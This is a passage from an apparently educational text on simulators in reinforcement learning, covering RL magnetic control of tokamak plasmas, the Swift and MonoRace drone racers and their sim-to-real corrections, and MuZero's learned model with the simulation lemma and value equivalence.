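|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Very tall plasma | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Plasma heated by a particle beam | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| D-shaped plasma with the D reversed | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake", with two X-points brought close together | 0.50 | 0.65 |

An X-point is a place where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma cancels out, so the contours of ψ cross. Physicists use X-points to direct escaping heat and particles to chosen parts of the wall. In the snowflake experiment, the policy reduced the distance between two X-points from 34 cm to 6.6 cm, with an average position error of 3.7 cm.

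The beam experiment tested the most obvious omission in the simulator, FGE, which has no model of heating. The pressure setting also stayed fixed within each training run. When the beam raised β_p to 1.12 partway through the experiment on TCV, the policy still kept both errors within the 5 kA and 2 cm limits. Training at many fixed pressures was apparently enough for the policy to handle the change.

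The shape errors are uncertain because TCV can't measure the plasma's outline directly. Degrave and colleagues estimated it afterwards by finding the solution of the Grad–Shafranov equation that best fit the magnetic measurements. Such estimates typically agree with camera images to within about 1 cm, so an error of 0.75 cm is smaller than the measurement uncertainty. The estimate also relies on the same force-balance assumption as the simulator, so a flaw in that assumption could affect both the policy's training and the measurement of its success.

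In another experiment, the team trained a policy to hold two separate plasmas, or "droplets", in the vessel at once. The simulator for this task was cruder in some respects. It ignored pressure, which made the equations easier to solve, and used an older equation for the current that was intended for steady conditions. Degrave and colleagues changed the starting state and the reward, and varied the droplets' electrical conductivity between runs. The policy held both droplets for the full 200 milliseconds while increasing the current in each. The team thinks existing methods could probably do the same, but only with much more engineering work.

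### Simulators learned from past experiments

TCV has a large database of past experiments, and Degrave and colleagues considered using it to improve their policy. They doubted that the data were varied enough, partly because different combinations of coil voltages can produce the same plasma shape. For a new shape such as the droplets, there would be little or no data. A physics-based simulator can still make predictions for new shapes, because the force-balance equation applies to them too.

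Learning from records makes more sense when the relevant equations are missing or too slow to solve. For example, the onset of a tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect and the plasma loses heat, is hard to calculate quickly. In 2024, Jaemin Seo and colleagues described a policy for preventing these instabilities at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They trained it with a neural network that had learned to predict the risk from past DIII-D experiments. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Niannian Wu and colleagues trained a model of the plasma's response as well as the controller at HL-3, a tokamak in China. The HL-3 team used a neural network in place of the slow calculation of the plasma's shape.

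A learned simulator can include effects that nobody has written an equation for, as long as they appear in the records. But its predictions become unreliable for plasmas unlike those in the records, and reinforcement learning tends to explore such plasmas. FGE, by contrast, can simulate plasmas that have never existed, though it is wrong in known ways about heat and pressure, even for ordinary plasmas.

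### Mismatch between model and machine

Once a simulator is good enough for a policy to work on the real machine, improving the policy's performance in simulation may not improve its performance on the machine much. Tracey and colleagues tested this on TCV with a simple task, holding a plasma in a fixed shape for one second. They compared an older policy, a policy trained with improved software, and a policy trained with both the improved software and a stricter reward for precision.

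| Policy | Shape error in simulation (cm) | Shape error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Older policy | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Improved software | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Improved software and stricter reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on the machine. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more precise policy performed worse under those conditions. The comparison uses only one experiment per policy, so the difference between 0.698 and 0.863 could be chance. The gap between simulation and machine is less likely to be chance, because it appears in all three rows of the table.

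A stricter reward reduced the average error in the snowflake's X-point position on TCV from 3.66 cm to 1.74 cm, but the error in simulation was only 0.27 cm. The experiment also ended early because, after about 0.58 seconds, the vertical oscillations grew until the policy lost control of the plasma.

Researchers have since tried similar controllers for other tokamaks. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, list demonstrations of magnetic control by reinforcement learning for five tokamaks: TCV, DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U. Their own controller, for EAST in China, has so far run only in simulation. They intend it for planning experiments and say it isn't accurate enough to use directly in real-time control.

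The first DIII-D experiments used a simulator with some of the physics that FGE lacks. The simulator in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) combined the Grad–Shafranov equation with a model of how heat and particles move between the plasma's centre and edge. In the first version of training, each simulated plasma started at a random temperature and then cooled, because the simulator included no external heating. On DIII-D, the resulting policies kept shape errors below 2 cm at low pressure, but the errors grew as heating beams raised the pressure.

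In the second version, Subbotin and colleagues took temperature and density curves from real experiments, multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4, and kept them fixed during each run. The new policies kept the average shape error to about 1.5 cm, and changes in heating no longer visibly affected the plasma's position. In the abstract, they credit the simulator's ability to model changes in temperature and pressure, but the better policies came from training that held these constant, much as on TCV. Covering the right range of pressures may therefore have mattered more than simulating how pressure changes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the new policies were also trained on more starting states and used a different reference plasma.

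In the second version, the policies still typically placed the X-point about 4 cm off its target vertically, though they came within about 0.4 cm horizontally. The errors clustered around particular values, which Subbotin and colleagues take as a sign that the difference between model and machine was the main limit on precision. The X-point's height depends on how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, which they hadn't controlled during training.

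Sorokin and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, reported further DIII-D experiments in May 2026. Before each simulated training run, they also switched off each magnetic sensor with a probability of 30%, so that the policy would learn to work with broken ones. They then tested it in simulation with 33 of the 114 sensors switched off, matching those actually out of service at DIII-D. The average shape error was 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for a policy trained specifically for those 33 failures. Training with a probability of 10% gave an error of 5.4 cm, and policies trained at 50% or 70% sometimes lost the X-point. Varying an uncertain parameter seems to work best when the range matches conditions on the real machine.

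For one plasma, the neural network's X-point error was 1.03 cm in the training simulator, 2.76 cm in an independently developed simulator, and 6.91 cm on DIII-D. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's magnetic sensors have a constant offset. The conventional control system's calibration corrects for it, but the neural network receives the raw measurements. If this explanation is right, testing in the second simulator couldn't have revealed the problem, because neither simulator included the offset. In the second simulator, the conventional controller held the shape of the same plasma more accurately than the neural network, with an error of 1.87 cm against 4.50 cm. However, engineers had tuned the conventional controller for that plasma, and it has no comparable protection against broken sensors.

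In China, Xing, Ma and colleagues gave their policy the narrower task of controlling only the plasma's height (*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, 2026). This let them use a much simpler model, in which the plasma moves up and down as a rigid object. They recalculated the model for every 10 milliseconds of a recorded experiment, so it combined physical equations with past data. To reproduce two recorded experiments, they still had to multiply the simulated height readings by 2.6 in one case and 2.3 in the other, and add realistic noise. Without these changes, the simulated plasma in the second case tended to swing widely or go out of control, although the real one had only oscillated.

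The policy took control in more than ten experiments on EXL-50U and kept the plasma stable each time. In the seven that Xing and colleagues analysed in detail, its average error was usually between 1 and 5 mm. This was similar to the conventional controller's error in the tenth of a second before the handover, and the policy used less voltage in all seven.

These comparisons covered only periods of fairly steady current. In one experiment, the policy stayed in control while the current fell, and the plasma drifted away from its target and oscillated more. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model and the changing plasma. The TCV policy had practised reducing the current in its simulator, whereas this one had trained on a reconstruction of a single earlier experiment. In simulation, feeding the policy its accumulated error cut a time-weighted measure of tracking error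 by almost 80%. Xing and colleagues expect periods of falling current to need a stronger remedy, such as a more robust policy or new estimates of the model's parameters during or between experiments.

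## A racing drone that corrects its simulator with measured errors

Drone racers steer small four-rotor aircraft through a course of gates, wearing headsets that show the view from an onboard camera. In June 2022, an autonomous drone called Swift raced three champion pilots in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers trained Swift's policy in a simulator.

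A policy that flies well in a simulator may crash a real drone. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and reality the reality gap. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences in how the simulated and real drones move, and to noise in the real drone's estimates of its own position and speed. The TCV team had dealt with such gaps by varying the simulator's parameters during training. Swift's team kept the drone's parameters fixed and measured the simulator's residuals, the differences between its predictions and measurements on the real track. They then added these errors to the simulator.

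### From camera images to 31 numbers

Swift carries a camera and an inertial measurement unit, a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. Its software tracks visual features between frames and combines them with the inertial readings to estimate how far the drone has moved. Like the delivery robot's dead reckoning, this estimate drifts, and it drifts badly at high speed because motion blur hides the features.

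A neural network finds the corners of the gates in the image, and the software compares them with a map of the track to work out where the drone is. A Kalman filter, which gives less weight to more uncertain sources of information, then estimates the drift and subtracts it.

The policy never receives the image itself. It reads 31 numbers:

| What they describe | How many |
|---|---|
| Position | 3 |
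| Velocity | 3 |
| Orientation | 9 |
| Positions of the next gate's four corners, relative to the drone | 12 |
| The previous command | 4 |

From these, the policy computes four commands: the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of three axes. Human pilots send the same four commands. The policy earned most of its reward for progress towards the next gate and some for keeping that gate in view, which improves the position estimate.

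### The flight equations

The simulator keeps track of the drone's position, orientation, velocity, rotation and motor speeds, with an equation for how each one changes. The first two are plain geometry: velocity changes position, and rotation changes orientation. The approximations start with the equation for velocity,

dv/dt = g + (f_prop + f_aero) / m

where g is gravity, m is the drone's mass, f_prop is the lift from the propellers and f_aero is every other force from the air, including drag. The model makes each propeller's lift proportional to the square of its speed, so a propeller that spins 10% faster lifts 21% more.

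For rotation, the simulator adds four torques and divides the sum by the drone's resistance to turning. The torques come from unequal lift between the propellers, motors speeding up or slowing down, the air, and the gyroscopic effect of a body already spinning. In the last equation, each motor approaches its target speed with a short lag. That target depends on the battery's voltage, which falls as the motors draw more power, so the team modelled the battery too.

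The air is the hard part, because nobody can easily derive its forces on a racing drone from first principles. Kaufmann and colleagues fitted polynomials to flight data instead. For the force along the drone's forward axis, the formula is

f_x = a·v_x + b·v_x|v_x| + c·Ω² + d·v_x·Ω²

where v_x is the speed along that axis, Ω² is the average squared motor speed, and a to d are fitted coefficients. Two drones with the same velocity and motor speeds therefore always feel the same force in the simulator, even if one of them is flying through air that another drone has just churned up.

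Using polynomials instead of a neural network kept the simulator fast. Training took 100 million steps and 50 minutes on a single workstation, or about 33,000 steps a second. Because the simulator was so much faster than the plasma one, Swift's team could easily retrain after changing it.

### Measuring the errors and adding them back

The team first trained a policy in the uncorrected simulator and flew it on the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in all. The policy took its position from a motion-capture system, which uses external cameras to track the drone very accurately. The drone also recorded the readings from its own sensors. The flights gave the team two sets of residuals, one for perception and one for motion.

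The perception residuals are the differences between the drone's estimates of its position, velocity and orientation and the motion-capture values. They looked random, in that the same stretch of track could produce a different error on each lap. The team modelled them with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case curves of error against the drone's state. It assumes that similar states have similar errors. In one dimension, the covariance between the errors at states z and z′ is

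σ² exp(−(z − z′)² / 2ℓ²)

plus a term for noise, where σ sets the typical size of the errors and ℓ sets how quickly they become unrelated. At a distance of ℓ, 61% of the covariance remains, and at 3ℓ about 1%. Each curve drawn from this distribution drifts smoothly, like the real estimate, whereas independent noise at every step would mostly average out. The team fitted nine Gaussian processes, one for each component of position, velocity and orientation.

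The motion residuals are the differences between the drone's real and simulated acceleration. They were largely repeatable, so the team predicted them with nearest-neighbour regression. For any state and thrust command, the simulator finds the five most similar of 800 to 1,000 recorded samples and uses their residuals to predict the error.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the simulator predicts an upward acceleration of 20 m/s² in a certain turn. In the five most similar recorded moments, the real drone's acceleration differed from the simulator's predictions by −1.2, −0.9, −1.1, −1.0 and −0.8 m/s². The average is −1.0, so the corrected simulator uses 19 m/s². If the correction stayed the same for half a second, about the time between gates at top speed, the drone would end up 12.5 cm lower than the original simulator predicted.

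Suppose the simulated drone is 4 m above the floor. In one training run, the curve sampled from the Gaussian process gives an error of +0.15 m at this point, so the policy receives a height of 4.15 m. In the next run, a different curve gives an error of −0.05 m, so the policy receives 3.95 m. To do well, the policy has to fly in a way that works with both errors.

The team added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. The resulting policy raced using only onboard sensors. A second round of measurement and training changed the lap time by only 0.02 seconds and the distance from the gates' centres by 9 cm. The team compared the two policies in simulation, so this suggests that one round was enough but doesn't establish it for the real track.

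### Fifteen wins in 25 races

The course had seven gates and a 75-metre lap, and the winner was the first to finish three laps. The human pilots had a week to practise on the course, and their drones had the same weight, shape and motors as Swift.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP world cup winner | 7 | 4 |
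| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of Vanover's best. If every race were a coin toss, Swift would still win at least 15 of 25 about 21% of the time, so the win count alone doesn't show that it was better than the champions, only that it could match them.

Some of Swift's advantage over human pilots had little to do with the simulator. It took off 120 milliseconds sooner on average and reacted to sensor input in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot. It also had inertial readings, while the pilots couldn't feel their drones accelerate. But the pilots had faster cameras, which took 120 frames a second compared with Swift's 30.

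### How rival methods fared

Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three other methods in simulation to find out how much the corrections mattered. The first was a policy trained in an idealised simulator without corrections. The second was a policy trained with random variation in the dynamics and observations. The third method computed the fastest possible path in advance and followed it with model predictive control.

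All four methods finished the course with idealised aerodynamics and exact knowledge of position, and the precomputed path was the fastest. The team then made the aerodynamics realistic, the position estimates noisy, or both. Swift still finished in every condition, with slightly slower laps, while none of its three rivals completed a single lap.

This test favoured Swift, because the noise came from the same Gaussian processes that it had trained with. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't entirely fair, and they ran another in which every method had access to the noise model. The rivals then got further round the track, but Swift was still the only one to complete it reliably. The corrections clearly helped, but random variation may have failed here more because of the particular version tested than because of the approach, which had worked on TCV and later worked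 for drones as well.

### What the corrections don't cover

The residuals are specific to the track, drone, sensors and surroundings in which the team measured them. Nearest-neighbour regression always uses the five closest recorded states, so when the drone is in a state unlike any in the recordings, the correction may have nothing to do with the true error. For a new course, the team would have to fly and measure again in a hall with motion capture, then retrain.

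Swift's perception system can also fail if the lighting changes, because it depends on the track looking as it did in training. The policy was not trained to recover from a crash either, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still works.

Swift's 31 numbers also include no information about the opponent. Human pilots slow down when they have a safe lead, but Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, so it may have taken too much risk when ahead and too little when behind. Of its ten losses, four came from colliding with the other drone, four from hitting a gate, and only two from being slower.

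### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

The next major test was a competition held by the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League. The organisers supplied the drones, each with one forward-facing camera and an inertial measurement unit. They banned motion capture and didn't let teams measure the track precisely. Without an external record of the drone's true position, teams couldn't compute residuals to correct their simulators the way Swift's team had.

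The winner was MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that it finished two laps of an 11-gate course in 16.56 seconds, with a top speed of 28 m/s. It beat three world-champion pilots in a knockout tournament, although none of them finished their heat against it, and in the final neither drone finished. It was probably still the faster racer, since the two pilots who completed other heats each took at least 19.7 seconds.

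MonoRace's designers improved their simulator's equations by hand instead of adding residuals. They included extra terms for drag and lift at high speed, then varied nearly every parameter during training, most of them by 40 or 50%. On the fastest lap, the forces on the real drone differed substantially from the simulator's standard values. The difference was usually within 30%, and the policy kept control even when it was larger.

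The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly, because it left out errors in the drone's visual estimate of its position. Swift's Gaussian processes had supplied just that. In Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, team member Guido de Croon explains that training took place in a stripped-down physics simulator with no images, and that the policy received an estimated state as its input. (Live Science also reports that the drone had no preloaded map, but Bahnam and colleagues describe a map of the gates that it used throughout.)

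The Delft team used prediction errors for a different purpose, to correct the camera's angle, which shifted on its flexible mount after almost every crash or repair. The software calculated where each gate should appear in the image from the map and the drone's estimated position. It then searched for the camera angles that made the predicted gates best overlap the gates in the actual image. In one test on real flight data, 40 attempts raised the overlap from 0.64 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Because the gates have a known size and shape, they could stand in for motion capture. This correction should also carry over to a different track better than a lookup table would, because it adjusts the cause of the error.

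A residual doesn't show whether the model or the sensor is wrong. In the sharpest turns, vibration and acceleration exceeded the accelerometer's 16 g limit and made its readings wildly wrong. The Delft software therefore compared each reading with the acceleration predicted by the flight equations. If the two differed by more than 22 m/s², it discarded the reading and used the prediction. The policy that won the time trial crashed in two of four flights without this rule and in none of three with it. There were very few flights, but recordings of the crashes support the explanation that bad accelerometer readings caused them. The model-based estimate traced the drone's path into the gate, while the accelerometer-based estimate didn't.

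Another entrant, described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), corrects the drift in its motion estimates, as Swift did. Autonomous racing has further to go with cars than with drones. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that the best autonomous car in the league's 2024 car event was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, but that times were much faster in the second season.

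### Adding the opponents

MonoRace also could not detect other drones. In the four-drone race in Abu Dhabi, it hit a slower drone while lapping it and came third.

The Zurich group that built Swift has since added opponents to its simulator. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that takes the relative position and velocity of every other drone as input. The policy trained against earlier versions of itself and a pool of 20 other policies, some of them reckless. The simulator also models downwash, the air that a drone's propellers push downwards, as a stream of particles that disturbs any drone flying through it. The team calls this a very coarse approximation.

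In simulation, each policy raced against copies of itself. When four copies of a policy that ignored opponents started together, they collided at the first gate 85% of the time because they all chose the same line. Averaged over races of different sizes, with up to eight drones, that kind of policy crashed in 78% of cases and the new policy in 23%. Yet in mixed four-drone races, the policies that ignored opponents took first place most often, since they were slightly faster when they didn't crash. Whether a racing model can leave out the other drones seems to depend on how the race is scored, and leaving them out may even help if only winning counts.

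The team also raced the new policy against Schaepper on the 75-metre layout. In five one-on-one races, the policy finished every time, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. His best solo laps were nearly as fast as the policy's, and Geles and colleagues attributed the difference in race results to the risks he took when he fell behind. The conditions were less even than in 2022, because the policy received both drones' exact positions from 42 motion-capture cameras, while Schaepper had only the view from his drone.

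This group has also stopped fitting residuals to a particular track. The team still used real flight data in the simulator's thrust model, but varied mass by 5% and most other parameters by 10%, and flew the policy without retraining it on measured errors. So neither MonoRace nor Swift's own successor uses Swift's full procedure. Varying parameters widely in training is easier and doesn't tie the policy to one hall. But *On Your Own* (2025), from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, still lists better transfer from simulation to reality among the field's open questions.

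TII's own drone was the fastest at the next A2RL championship, in January 2026, with a lap of 12.03 seconds. But it narrowly lost the final to the human champion MinChan Kim, according to the organisers' press release, ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). With the score at four races each, the drone hit a gate in the decider and couldn't recover, according to an Arabic account, Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*. A TII researcher told the newspaper that unfamiliar lighting can affect the drone's camera, that turbulence from a nearby drone can make it lose control, and that Kim could recover from a crash but their drone could not.

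## A game-playing program whose model leaves out the board

MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plans with a model that predicts only how good a position is, which moves look promising and what reward comes next. The simulators for TCV and Swift, by contrast, predicted physical quantities, such as a plasma's current or a drone's velocity, that engineers could check against measurements. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained versions of MuZero to play Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and 57 Atari video games without programming in the rules. MuZero's model may keep track of the stones on a Go board or the ball on a screen, but its training doesn't require it to.

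### How MuZero plans and learns

AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, searches with the actual rules of the game. It uses them to work out the board after each imagined move, the legal replies and whether the game has ended. MuZero replaces the rules with three functions, all of them neural networks:

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | recent observations, such as the last 8 Go positions or 32 Atari frames | a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers |
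| Dynamics | a hidden state and an imagined action | the reward for that action and the next hidden state |
| Prediction | a hidden state | a policy (a probability for each action) and a value |

To choose a move, the program first converts the current position into a hidden state. It then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences of moves. Each round of the search, called a simulation, follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a move not yet in the tree. The dynamics function computes the hidden state after that move, the prediction function estimates that state's value, and the program updates the average value of every move on the path. The program never works out what the board would look like. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari.

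At each branching point, the search follows the move with the highest score on

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability that the predicted policy gives it, N is the number of simulations that have continued from this position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is about 1.25. For example, suppose that 100 simulations have continued from a position. Move A has Q = 0.6, P = 0.5 and 80 visits, while move B has Q = 0.5, P = 0.4 and 20 visits. A scores 0.68 and B scores 0.74, so the search tries B next, although A has looked better so far. An untried move starts with Q = 0, so if its P is 0.001, it scores about 0.01 and the search ignores it. After the last simulation, MuZero chooses its real move according to how often the search tried each one.

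For training, MuZero plays many games and stores them. The training program picks a moment from a stored game, computes the hidden state, and applies the dynamics function five times using the actions that MuZero actually took. At each step, it compares three predictions with their targets:

- The target for the reward is the reward that MuZero received.
- The target for the value is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the sum of the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows, with discounting.
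- The target for the policy is the share of simulations that the search gave to each move.

The program adds up the errors and adjusts all three networks together to reduce the total. The search usually finds better moves than the predicted policy alone, so copying the search improves the policy, which then improves the next search.

Because none of these targets describes the board, two positions that look different can share a hidden state if they lead to the same rewards, values and policies. MuZero still uses some knowledge of the rules, since it considers only legal moves in the current position. Deeper in the search tree, it has no list of legal moves and can search past the end of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

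### Results in games and a use outside them

In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, though AlphaZero had the exact rules. Across the 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's. The best earlier program, R2D2, had no model of the games and a median of 1,921%. MuZero outscored it in 42 games.

The learned model also worked in much longer searches than those used in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the finished Go program up to 10 seconds per move instead of about 0.1, and it still performed as well as AlphaZero with a perfect model. Longer searches helped less in Atari, where scores stopped rising at about 100 simulations per move. The team suggests that the model was less accurate there.

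To see what the model contributed, the researchers trained a similar network on Ms. Pacman by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly, without a model or a search. This network learned more slowly than the original program and finished with a much lower score.

MuZero has also been used outside games. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Mandhane and colleagues (2022), who applied MuZero to rate control in VP9, a video compression format. Rate control means deciding how much data to use for each frame so that the video looks as good as possible within a size limit. A model for this task has to predict how each choice affects quality and size, which should be much easier than predicting the frames themselves.

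### What an accurate model guarantees

A model that was right about everything would serve any task, so accuracy might seem the safer aim. But small errors in a model can add up to large errors in value. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002). It compares the value of a policy in the environment, V, with its value in the model, V̂:

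|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_P R_max / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward. ε_P is the largest error in the transition probabilities, measured as total variation, the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states.

Suppose the model predicts rewards perfectly, misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, and has R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99. The highest possible value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. At worst, a misplaced outcome loses all future reward, so the expected loss from each step's error is up to 0.01 × 100 = 1, or 0.99 after discounting by one step. The error can occur at every step, and summing the discounted losses multiplies 0.99 by 100. The bound is therefore 99 out of a possible 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

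The bound is partly so weak because it overcounts. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the model misplace a fresh 1% at every step, which after enough steps comes to more than all the probability there is. In fact, the model's forecast and the truth must still overlap by at least 0.99ᵗ after t steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives the bound

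1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P))

which comes to 49.75 in the example.

No general bound can be lower, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches this one. The environment has one state that gives a reward of 1 at every step and another that gives no reward, and the agent never leaves the state it starts in. The model is correct except that it includes a 1% chance, at each step, of moving permanently from the rewarding state to the other. The true value of the rewarding state is 100, but its value under the model is 50.25.

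An agent that plans with the model can lose up to twice the value error, because the model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the one the agent picks. That loss could be as large as 99.5 (twice 49.75), so even the improved bound guarantees very little about how well the agent will do. Values are guaranteed to be within 1 point of the truth only if the model misplaces no more than about 0.01% of the probability at each step.

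These bounds are worst cases, and most models with a 1% error will do much better. The bounds are pessimistic because they ignore which outcomes the model confuses. Confusing two outcomes of equal value does no harm, but the lemma counts it like any other error.

### Value equivalence

Suppose the delivery robot's building has a faulty lift, which stops at floor 1 or floor 3 with equal chance and never at floor 2. The robot has a parcel for floor 3 and earns 10 for delivering it there. It earns 5 if it leaves the parcel on floor 2, where a colleague will collect it, and nothing if it leaves the parcel on floor 1. In the robot's model, the lift always stops at floor 2.

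The model is wrong about every trip, but it gives the right value for taking the lift, since the average of 0 and 10 is 5. If giving the parcel to a porter earned a guaranteed reward of 4, the robot would correctly choose the lift, and if the reward were 6, it would correctly choose the porter. The robot makes the right choice even though the model's transition error, as measured in the simulation lemma, is 1, the largest possible.

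This changes when someone sends a parcel to floor 2. Floor 2 is now worth 10 and the other floors nothing, so the lift's value is 10 under the model, but its true value is 0. The robot will keep taking the lift and never reach floor 2.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when a model is good enough in this sense. Their definition uses the Bellman operator of a policy π, a calculation that turns one function of the state, v, into another:

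B_π v(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) v(s′)

The right-hand side is the same as in the equation for the value of a policy, except that v can be any function that gives each state a number. Applying the operator repeatedly, from any starting v, leads to the policy's true value. Using the model's rewards and transitions instead of R and T gives the model's operator, B̂_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

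B̂_π v = B_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

How much a model can get wrong depends on how many policies and functions it has to satisfy. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the model's probabilities for the three floors, which must add up to 1. The model gets the original task right if 0p₁ + 5p₂ + 10p₃ = 5. This simplifies to p₁ = p₃, so any model that gives floors 1 and 3 the same probability will work, whether that probability is one half, one tenth or zero. The new task adds the condition 10p₂ = 0. Only the exact model, with probabilities of ½, 0 and ½, satisfies both conditions.

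Grimm and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Each new function adds conditions on the model's probabilities, unless it is a combination of functions already in the set. Doubling every reward in the original task, for instance, would add nothing. Each new policy can bring in actions whose effects the model could previously get wrong. With 100 states and 4 actions, a model has 39,600 transition probabilities that can vary freely. Four policies, one for each action, and 100 independent functions are enough to determine them all. An agent that had to pursue many different goals would therefore need a model close to the exact one.

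A small set lets a model use its limited capacity on what matters for the task. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained for maximum likelihood, the usual method, which gives as much probability as possible to the transitions in the data. They restricted the capacity of both kinds and planned with each in small tasks, including cart-pole and a grid of four connected rooms. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when capacity was tight. Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available, because it makes compromises to fit transitions that don't affect the task.

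### Proper value equivalence

It is hard to know in advance which functions a planner will need, and only the exact model works for all of them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to choose functions. The model has to match the result of applying the Bellman operator indefinitely, which is the policy's value, rather than the result of applying it once. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the environment, from every state.

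Many models usually meet this requirement, even when the set of policies includes every possible one. In the lift example, ordinary value equivalence for all functions includes the function that assigns 10 to floor 2 and 0 to the other floors, even if nobody will ever send a parcel to floor 2. Proper value equivalence excludes this function because no policy has those values in the original task. A model can also give any behaviour to features that never affect reward, such as the colour of the walls.

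Grimm and colleagues prove that if one of these models gets the value right for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. If the model gets the value of even one such policy wrong, the guarantee can fail, since that policy might be the only best one.

Such a model can include moves that the environment doesn't allow. In the grid of four rooms, one model with the right value for every policy had the agent moving diagonally. Its errors cancelled out, as the errors did in the lift example. But they cancel only for the rewards that the model was built for, so proper value equivalence doesn't guarantee the right values if the agent's goal changes.

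The theory also explains part of MuZero's success. Grimm and colleagues show that reducing the error on a simplified version of MuZero's training objective pushes the model towards proper value equivalence, given an assumption about how smooth the value errors are. However, this result covers only the policy MuZero is currently following, while the guarantee of finding the best policy requires equivalence for all deterministic policies. They tried to narrow this gap by also training the model on the values of MuZero's past policies, which slightly improved its median Atari score.

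### What MuZero's model has learned

Jinke He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model predicts values correctly in practice. They trained 80 agents on cart-pole, Breakout (an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks) and Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence actually produced.

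The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were very accurate one or two steps ahead but got worse over longer sequences. Even at 5 to 10 steps, the length used in training, the errors were large enough that He and colleagues concluded the model wasn't fully value equivalent for the policy that had produced its data.

The errors were larger for unfamiliar behaviour. He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of 8 actions in cart-pole and of 4 in the other two games, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to take them. The less likely a sequence was, the worse the model predicted its reward. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at predicting the value of policies that the same agent learned later. This limits planning, because the search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict a higher value for it. *A Survey on Model-based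 Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma that fits these findings, since its bound grows as the policy differs more from the one that collected the data.

To see how well MuZero's model supports planning by itself, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates in its search with random play inside the model, and gave every action the same prior probability. The resulting search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In cart-pole it worked to some extent, but far less well than the same search with the true dynamics.

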